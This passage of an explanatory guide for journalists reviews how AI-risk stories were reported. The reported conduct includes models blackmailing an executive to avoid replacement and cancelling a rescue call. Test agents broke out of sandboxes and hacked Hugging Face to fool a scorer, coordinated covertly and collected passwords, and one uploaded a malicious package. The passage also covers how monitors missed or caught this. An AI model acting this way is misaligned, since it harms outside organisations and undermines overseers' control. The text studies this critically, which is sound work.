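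A month later, Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that handled a company's email. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was turning away from that goal, and an executive was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the company's new aims. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

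The researchers then varied the scenario to find the cause of the blackmail. When the models faced replacement but no conflict over goals, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86 runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped entirely. With neither a threat nor a conflict, none of the models blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that threats and conflicting goals caused the behaviour in these scenarios, which the May system card had not shown.

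Anthropic's blackmail experiment is poor evidence of how often models would blackmail people elsewhere. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. They ruled out gentler solutions, for instance by implying that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. They also put the important facts next to each other, so a model might have thought it was supposed to use the affair for blackmail. Anthropic knew of no model behaving this way in real use, and wrote that the research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

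The study's most extreme scenario trapped Kyle in a server room without enough oxygen and let the model cancel the call for help. Most of the models tested cancelled it at least some of the time, and Opus 4 did so in 65 out of 100 runs. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived". The title of Salib (2025), *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, a commentary first published by the legal site Lawfare, put the reader in the invented executive's place, much as the Entrepreneur headline had done. But Salib wrote "might" and put "simulations" directly under the title. Fortune (2025) likewise mentioned "fictional test scenarios" and reported Anthropic's warning that it had set up the tests to leave the models little choice.

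Some critics think such tests show only that models do as people tell them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes this objection to a story that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. Hinton said researchers had told a chatbot that they were going to replace it, then discovered that it had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". "This has already happened," he added. According to transcripts from Apollo Research, a person had given the chatbot a goal and told it to care about that goal. Hinton left out these instructions and presented a test result as a real-world event.

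The objection is weaker against the June study, and a reporter who dismissed all the findings as a chatbot following orders would also have been wrong. Several models used blackmail without any goal in their instructions, and a direct order not to use people's personal affairs as leverage only reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The models may also have detected that they were being tested. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Anthropic took this as a sign that its experiments might understate the problem, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. By October 2025 the scenarios had become hard to use, since a low rate of blackmail is not very reassuring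 if the model recognises the test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results because the model had so often recognised the tests.

Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026 mentioned substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They had moved on to studying less dramatic failures in simulated workplaces, such as altering records or hiding a change to a program. These failures are much less likely than blackmail to make headlines, though they are much more likely to happen in an office.

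### Break-ins at real companies

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of real organisations. Developers run security tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it is. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into another computer to obtain a hidden piece of information. Developers usually turn off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the model can do without them. The computers used in the tests are supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

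OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were searching for the answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it showed that "theoretical capabilities" measured in earlier evaluations applied in the real world.

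Words such as "escaped" and "broke out" are accurate for this incident. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the first report in Fortune, also correctly gave the motive as cheating. The word "secretly" is more doubtful, because OpenAI had not said that the models hid anything from people. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a story for the German broadcaster DW, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, whose announcement did not contain it.

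Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) made the incident sound too small. OpenAI made mistakes, but the models took a long series of steps towards a target they had picked themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) had the plainest headline, although it mentioned only one model and OpenAI had named a combination. The article reported that removing the safeguards had mattered.

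A month later it was clear that the incident was more serious than the first reports had suggested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described how agents (separate running copies of its models) had found a way to leave one another messages although they were supposed to work alone. They divided up the work, and some referred to the group as a "swarm". Others refused to take part and called the group's actions unethical. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on what the company had missed, which was also fair because an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May.

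OpenAI gave the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts for an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board in one week, and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation covered a single week and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. According to OpenAI, these efforts did not improve the agents' scores, because the agents had misunderstood how the company was marking the test.

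After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left them connected. No model tried to escape. Anthropic concluded that the fault lay mostly in how people had run the tests, and that the models had arguably been reasonable to think that what they found was part of the exercise.

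Fortune (2026) then reported that Claude had hacked the three organisations "after exploiting weaknesses in their testing environments". That had happened at OpenAI, but Anthropic had specifically said that its models got online by an open path. The error is easy to understand, since the cases emerged within ten days of each other and sounded alike, but it made a poorly isolated test environment look like a breakout by the model.

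*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident and withdrew much of the company's own July diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 had understood that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target, and it almost never questioned this assumption. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

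To test how much that stated belief mattered, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the behaviour as misaligned and identified two problems, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue) and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also admitted that in July it had relied on what Claude wrote to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed.

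A journalist who accurately reported the July diagnosis therefore passed on a claim that Anthropic retracted six weeks later. Checking a headline against the primary document is necessary, but a company's record of what its model did is better evidence than its early explanation of why. In July, a careful reporter would have stated the break-ins as facts and attributed the explanation to the company.

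A similar case involving Meta followed in August. The headline of Gold (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, was precise, but the CNN story began by adding Meta to "the list of companies with AI agents going rogue". Further down, it quoted Irregular, which had also run Meta's test, as saying that the case "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) began with a model that had accessed the internet "on its own" and mentioned the misconfiguration two paragraphs later. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported the testing company's error in its opening sentence without leaving out the break-in.

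Google confirmed a similar case in which Gemini hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. Willison (2026) linked to a story that called it the "First Known Breakout by Google's AI", but filed it under "accidental cyberattacks". "Breakout" would be accurate only if the model got past a barrier. Claude Mythos 5 did not need to break out in a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given it access to the internet, where it then took a series of unauthorised actions.

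"Rogue" is harder to judge than "escaped" because it has two meanings. In everyday speech, an employee who does something nobody authorised has gone rogue, and reporters can defend the word in that sense for all these incidents. In discussions of AI risk, a rogue AI is one that pursues its own aims and resists human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its cases and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents came closer to this second meaning. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group, and OpenAI wrote that the incident raised the possibility of losing control of such systems. But the incident began with the agents trying to pass a test. A reporter can write that a model broke into a company without permission while trying to pass a test, which takes only a few more words than "went rogue" and is much less open to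 misreading.

### How fast the boundary moves

When Anthropic published its blackmail study in June 2025, it said it knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved like that. Fifteen months later, it described harm to real systems. The evidence that a model will take damaging actions nobody asked for in order to finish a task now included actual harm as well as controlled experiments, although the harm happened during tests. The evidence that models will fight to avoid being shut down had not changed in this way, as none of these companies reported a model that broke into anything to save itself.

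Capabilities have advanced even faster. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark compiled by the research group Epoch AI, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

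Scores have risen more slowly on a test of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and had people judge whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had solved nearly all of FrontierMath. Astra's mathematics score was therefore a very poor guide to whether it could replace most freelancers, and the 2.5% figure no longer described the best agents.

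The same two figures show the limits of extrapolation. A straight line through 2.5% and 41.3% reaches 100% around the middle of 2028. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the rise must slow at some point, but the line cannot be used to predict when. The projects still unsolved may be the hardest ones, or one more improvement may solve most of them at once.

A mathematical proof demonstrates capability better than any benchmark because it leaves no doubt about whether the questions were a fair sample or the marking was too lenient. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities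 to build scientific understanding* (2026) came with the proof in a form that a computer can check line by line. A reporter can write without hedging that AI proved the conjecture.

Such results are relevant to only parts of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The usual argument requires AI to become far more capable than people, act in the world for long periods without much supervision, and pursue a goal incompatible with human survival. It also requires people to fail to notice or correct this in time.

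The mathematical results make the first idea more plausible than it was in 2025, at least for intellectual work. The Remote Labor Index and the break-ins are relevant to the second, because Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch in those tests. A journalist who treated either idea as science fiction in December 2026 would be ignoring this evidence.

Evidence about the fourth is mixed. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that the company had checked beforehand, which suggests that containment becomes harder as models improve. But OpenAI also found that its latest monitoring system, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's insistence that everything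 was simulated. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Test scores don't measure what a system will aim at. A model proves a conjecture because someone asked it to, and an equally capable model with terrible aims could produce the same proof. A headline that treats a new record in mathematics as a step towards extinction leaves out what the system would aim at.

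Some researchers reply that a system doesn't need harmful goals to be dangerous, because money, access and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. OpenAI's agents are a small example, since they had the harmless goal of passing a test but ended up collecting passwords that might be useful later. This is limited evidence because the test was about hacking, and collecting passwords is a normal part of hacking. The same behavior would be more worrying in a model given an unrelated task, such as booking a flight.

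Greater capability does not seem to change behaviour in one direction. OpenAI found that attempts at complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its unreleased model. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may be weak evidence of what they would do to a company they had identified as real.

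## Social media posts reported as news

A series of posts on X is probably the most widely read warning about AI so far. In them, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day the posts were national news in the United States, and some of the reports added little to them.

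### Event, testimony and evidence

A reporter can treat a post like Coxon's as an event, because someone resigned and publicly gave his reasons. The reporter can also treat it as testimony about what the writer saw and heard at work, or as evidence that its claim is true, in this case that AI may kill everyone.

The event, the testimony and the claim about extinction each need different checks. To report the event, a journalist has to establish that the account belongs to the person named and that the resignation happened, which may take one call to the employer. Checking the testimony takes longer, because the journalist needs to know where the writer worked, for how long and on what, and whether others who were there agree. The writer's motives and old friendships also matter, because readers are relying on the writer's word. They matter much less to whether AI could cause extinction, because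 the relevant arguments and measurements are the same whoever posts about them. To check that claim, a reporter has to look at the arguments or ask people who have studied them and disagree.

Suppose a nurse resigns and posts that the wards are understaffed and the hospital will go bankrupt within a year. The hospital can confirm the resignation, and other nurses can confirm the shortage. Neither fact shows anything about the hospital's finances, but a story that reports both as confirmed will make the bankruptcy sound more likely.

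### How journalists treat posts

In an experiment published as *Twitter's Influence on News Judgment* (2018), Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux asked 212 working journalists in the United States to rate the newsworthiness of items, some made to look like tweets and others like Associated Press headlines. Journalists who seldom used Twitter for work rated the tweets as less newsworthy. Those who routinely used it in their reporting, and less experienced journalists, considered the tweets just as newsworthy as the headlines.

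McGregor and Molyneux saw a risk that journalists who use Twitter heavily may all chase the same story, and that those who use it less may miss a real one. However, the experiment measured judgments of newsworthiness, and a journalist can reasonably think a false tweet is news, so the results don't show that the heavy users believed what they read.

In a later study, *Legitimating a Platform*, the same pair examined how American news stories quoted tweets. They found that journalists treated tweets more like ready-made content to drop into an article than like a source whose statements need checking. Sometimes reporters had not even checked who was writing. In 2018 Josephine Lukito, Chris Wells and colleagues searched 33 major American outlets for tweets by accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation whose staff posed as ordinary Americans. They found such tweets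 in 32 of the outlets.

Nobody had reason to doubt who Coxon was, because colleagues replied to him by name. The difficulty was in everything after that.

### The first eight days

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. He published seven posts on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, after talking to the Wall Street Journal. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that the Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts that cover AI policy had reposted it with comments within 15 minutes. paddo took this for an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time.

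Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. He added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

One of the earliest reports, and one of the most careful, was *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web on Wednesday morning. Coxon had complained that both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The article pointed out that he had not called either company's work fake. The AP's story followed that afternoon. Senator Bernie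 Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Coxon gave interviews to Axios, Time, Wired and CBS.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower releases, and on Sunday he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the two men's texts and found they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. By then the first post had 169 million views.

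Coxon was becoming a campaigner. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that he would speak on 15 September at a Future of Life Institute event, alongside Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The day after the event, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, published by the London business paper City AM, that the UK parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence.

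### The Associated Press story

Many readers saw the AP's report through other outlets. MPR News, a public radio network in Minnesota, ran it on the Wednesday as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Everything in it about Coxon came from his posts. He had not answered the AP's messages, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had immediately responded. The rest was background on the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's cautious reputation, the two companies' plans to sell shares and their competition with China. The AP quoted no outside expert on whether the danger was real, and this version did not mention Hubinger.

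The AP openly attributed both claims to Coxon, writing that he "said he is resigning" and "said he spent three years" at the two companies, so an attentive reader could tell that it had confirmed neither. But the unanswered messages make it look as if Coxon had gone quiet, when he had talked to the Journal before he posted and was talking to Axios on the day the AP's story came out.

The AP changed other details too. Coxon had written that "the people building AI" believed it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. In the AP's paraphrase, "some" of those people believed it could threaten human life. The agency may have thought the original too sweeping, but quoting the claim and then questioning it would have been better. The AP also wrote that both companies' models had "broken out of testing environments", which was true only of OpenAI's.

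The AP overstated the posts' audience when it wrote that they had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". X counts views, and someone who scrolls past a post several times can add several to the total, so the number of people was smaller. Axios and Fortune both wrote "views".

Even the correct view count doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with those for two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which accused the company of putting products before safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. All three men made much the same complaint. Lichtenberg thought the public had changed more than the argument, mainly because so many Americans had turned against data centres in the months before.

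Lichtenberg also applied the idea of an availability cascade, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it and others hear it more often. The process works equally well for true and false claims. paddo preferred a simpler explanation, that Coxon's thread spread because senior colleagues confirmed it in public, which had not happened before. Both explanations could be right, but in either case a reporter who cites the view count as a reason to take the warning seriously adds to the cascade.

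Other outlets then published the agency's story. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) appeared under "Science", although it reported a resignation. On 10 September, Fortune ran a longer version, Huamani (2026), *'Gambling with our lives'*, which added the senator's response, the agreement of two current Anthropic employees and the view of sceptics that such warnings make the products seem all-powerful. The story was better but the headline was worse. It said Coxon quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", which presented a post about an event and a belief as eyewitness testimony. The lab in the headline is Anthropic, where he had worked for a few months, and the article described nothing that he saw there.

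### How other outlets handled it

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Marks at length and then told readers that these "vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". It gave two reasons for publishing them anyway: people in government needed to know that AI's own creators thought catastrophe was possible, and the researchers had seen models the public had not. Few outlets explained themselves so plainly. But the second reason is weaker than it looks, because none of the three described anything an unreleased model had done that would make extinction more likely.

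Axios was less careful about dates. It reported in its opening line that all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had given that date, but Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, and Marks had written that it could happen in the next few years. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, written for the left-wing British site Novara Media, made a similar change inside quotation marks. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was a little over three years away rather than ten.

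Both headlines, like many others, also left out that Coxon was describing what people who build AI believe. He plainly shared their fear, since he went on to write that no other human activity was as dangerous, but he could testify to what his colleagues believed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented the claim as Coxon's account of what the teams building AI believed, and then gave Hubinger's reply.

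CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) had the advantage of an interview, but its summary used his remark that AI development "doesn't look that different from" the film Terminator, which creates an image without giving reasons. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?*, Rascoe (2026) put that question to Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, who had no part in the dispute. Asking an outsider is the right approach when the issue is the content of a post, but NPR didn't do so until Sunday, five days after the thread.

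*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune's daily news report, misdated the posts to Monday instead of Tuesday but was otherwise among the most useful reports. Nolan explained that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, quoted the arguments Marks had added, and cited a survey of machine-learning researchers that did not depend on anyone at Anthropic.

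In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) asked what anyone was supposed to do about the claim. Coxon had supplied no emails or screenshots, named no project that someone could shut down, and described no occasion when managers ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

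These critics were right about the testimony, and Krietzberg's point counts against every headline that used the word "whistleblower". But asking for screenshots makes more sense when someone alleges negligence than when someone warns about the future. If the danger comes from several companies racing each other, there may be no single email that proves it. Forlini, who thought the post valuable on balance, also suggested that a vague resignation might make it easier for others to speak.

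Jeff Jarvis, a media critic and former journalism professor, called The Wall Street Journal's profile of Coxon credulous. An embargo makes that charge more serious because it gives a newspaper more time to check claims than a reporter chasing a viral post has.

Some writers passed judgement in their headlines. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* both mocked him and presented him as an eyewitness. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* was openly sarcastic, but its reporter noticed, as more solemn coverage had not, that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. He had a point, but his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented an employee's estimate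 of a risk as a threat.

### Sorting the thread's claims

Coxon's thread mixed claims of all three kinds, often within one post.

| What Coxon wrote | How a reporter can use it | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| He had resigned from Anthropic | Event | Anthropic or his colleagues |
| He had spent three years on pretraining at the two companies | Event | Dates of employment at each |
| Executives sound sensible in the press and express fear privately | Testimony | Others who heard them |
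| OpenAI's staff have not absorbed what is at stake | Testimony | Interviews with more of the staff |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Testimony | Surveys and public statements |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" and transform any field overnight | Evidence for its content | Test results and trends |
| No other human activity is as dangerous | Evidence for its content | Comparison with other risks, such as nuclear war |

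The resignation was soon beyond doubt. The claim about what AI developers believe held up fairly well, because Hubinger wrote "we" and Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Their statements also lend some support to what Coxon wrote about private fears. But a handful of safety researchers at one company cannot speak for everyone who builds AI. A July letter asking for tools to slow development deliberately is broader evidence. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it by Lichtenberg's count, and more than 1,300 by Nolan's. The letter shows widespread concern, but not a shared belief in extinction by 2030.

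The replies added almost nothing on whether AI will kill anyone. Hubinger and Marks gave independent accounts of the mood at Anthropic, but on extinction they relied on the same arguments as Coxon, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Marks also mentioned the summer's break-ins at real companies, which a reader could look up, but they are weak evidence that AI will soon be able to "hack anything".

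"Neither company is acting responsibly" is the hardest line to classify. It is an opinion about strategy that an outsider could also hold, but it sounds like testimony, and many readers must have thought Coxon had watched Anthropic cut corners. When Axios asked him the next day, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His charge was therefore that taking part in the race is irresponsible in itself.

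### Disputes about Coxon

In that interview, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Coxon also said that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees there don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six months, so he left with none. According to paddo, the Daily Caller dated his move from OpenAI to July, which would mean he was at Anthropic for ten weeks at most, and some critics put it at six weeks. These accounts conflict, and Anthropic could presumably have said which was correct.

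The length of his employment matters a good deal in judging his testimony about Anthropic, which rests on a few months in a job that was not about safety. It has very little bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and none on whether he resigned. His testimony about OpenAI rests on more experience. Gizmodo reported that he had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o.

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the suspicion that he was advertising Anthropic's products, and Forlini wrote that it protected him from accusations of hypocrisy. But he still held equity in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. He made a real sacrifice by passing up Anthropic shares he would have received two months later, but the interview's headline said he gave up his equity, which made it sound as though he had returned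 shares he already owned.

A week after the thread, Ben Goertzel, the researcher for whose book Legg had suggested the term AGI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that the press had the story backwards, and that Coxon had feared AGI long before he worked on it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Goertzel reported that in 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of the movement's funding.

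Goertzel admitted that the exact sum was "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seemed to be public. He also thought Coxon's fears were sincere and his technical record excellent. Goertzel's larger claim, that Coxon took jobs at the labs to change them from inside and then deliberately chose when to act, is a guess. A scholarship and a fellowship are evidence of whom Coxon knew and perhaps what he was reading, but not of why he accepted a job.

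If Goertzel is right about the early links, they should lower a reader's confidence in one common version of the story, in which a programmer becomes frightened by what he is building. Someone who already expects catastrophe may also notice different things at work. The links don't affect whether the argument about superintelligence is correct, and Coxon could have picked it up in 2021 and still be right. Goertzel also has a side in this dispute, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and arguing with the people who want to stop it.

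On 24 September Pirate Wires, a technology publication, cited unnamed "familiar sources" in a post on X reporting that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. It wrote that one source had direct knowledge that the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The post contrasted the sources' account with Coxon's earlier denial that he was working with any third-party organisation, but included no new reply from him or the firm.

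The claim that the firm was arranging interviews before he posted is more damaging than the claim that he hired help. Anyone with 100 million views and a full inbox might do that, and the Journal's exclusive had already shown that the announcement was not spontaneous. But if the firm was arranging interviews beforehand, then others had a hand in the launch and his denial was false or at least evasive, which would be a reason to trust his uncorroborated testimony less. That claim, however, came from a single anonymous source.

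This report spread the same way Coxon's had. Within hours a user of the conservative forum Free Republic had copied the post there, with a link back to X (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). The next day the conservative site RedState published *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" is slang for documentary proof, but Pirate Wires had offered the word of people it would not identify. Critics had complained that Coxon gave no documentary proof either, and an anonymous claim about a publicist deserves the same checks as a named researcher's claim about a lab.

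### Two posts about what AI can do

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, conceded that the model had found only solutions already in the literature, though he maintained that finding them was hard and useful.

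Unlike a post announcing a resignation or recounting a private experience, this one was useful only as evidence for its claim, which a reporter could have tested with one message to Bloom. By the time TechCrunch covered the affair as OpenAI's "embarrassing" math, the correction was the news. An outlet that had rushed to report the original claim would have published a falsehood, even if it quoted the post accurately. Anyone who concluded from the episode that AI could not do original mathematics would also have been badly wrong a year later, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture.

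Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening*, which he posted on X in February 2026, is closer to Coxon's thread. Shumer, who runs an AI company, compared the moment with February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed the coming pandemic. He wrote that he could now describe software to an AI model, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished work that needed no corrections. He argued that lawyers, accountants and doctors would soon have the same experience. The essay drew tens of millions of views within days, and Fortune republished it as commentary.

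Shumer's account of his own working day is testimony that a reporter could have checked by asking to watch him work or to see the instructions and the finished programs. His record was another reason to check. In September 2024 he had announced a language model called Reflection 70B as the best of its kind, then apologised after outside testers could not reproduce the scores. His afternoon of programming is also weak evidence for his forecast about other professions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Shumer gave no data to show that the systems could build complicated software without errors. He added that the essay cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete but did not mention that they use a standard of 50% success.

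Marcus was right about the evidence in the essay. But Shumer seems to have been right about the direction of change, since scores on the Remote Labor Index had risen steeply by November, although the best agent still failed at more than half of the projects. Readers could see from the commentary label that the republished essay was one man's opinion, but not which parts of it anyone had checked.

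### Why report such posts at all

An editor could avoid most of these problems by ignoring posts until someone has confirmed everything in them, but this would hurt employees who have few other ways to be heard. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, a practice OpenAI then dropped. The next month thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking any law.

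Since January 2026, a California act has protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or their superiors. It applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, which may exclude pretraining researchers, and it doesn't cover telling the public. Speaking up can still seem dangerous to employees. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported in October that three researchers dismissed by OpenAI thought their removal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts.

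Coxon had the Wall Street Journal waiting, but the posts let him publish his argument in full and in his own words, which an interview could not. Anyone could compare the posts with the newspapers' accounts, which makes several of the errors in the coverage easy to find.

Coxon's resignation was also a fact, and it had consequences. Senators responded to it, Anthropic's chief executive had to answer it, and a parliament wanted to hear more. Readers who hadn't heard about it would have been puzzled by the next two weeks of AI politics. By Thursday morning, reporters could have told them that a researcher had left Anthropic after about four months, following a longer spell at OpenAI, because he thought the race between AI companies might end in human extinction. They could have added that several colleagues shared his fear, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and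 that other experts dispute the arguments behind the extinction warning.

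## Probabilities of extinction and dates for AGI

Several outlets that covered Coxon's resignation led with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The British radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, had already cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

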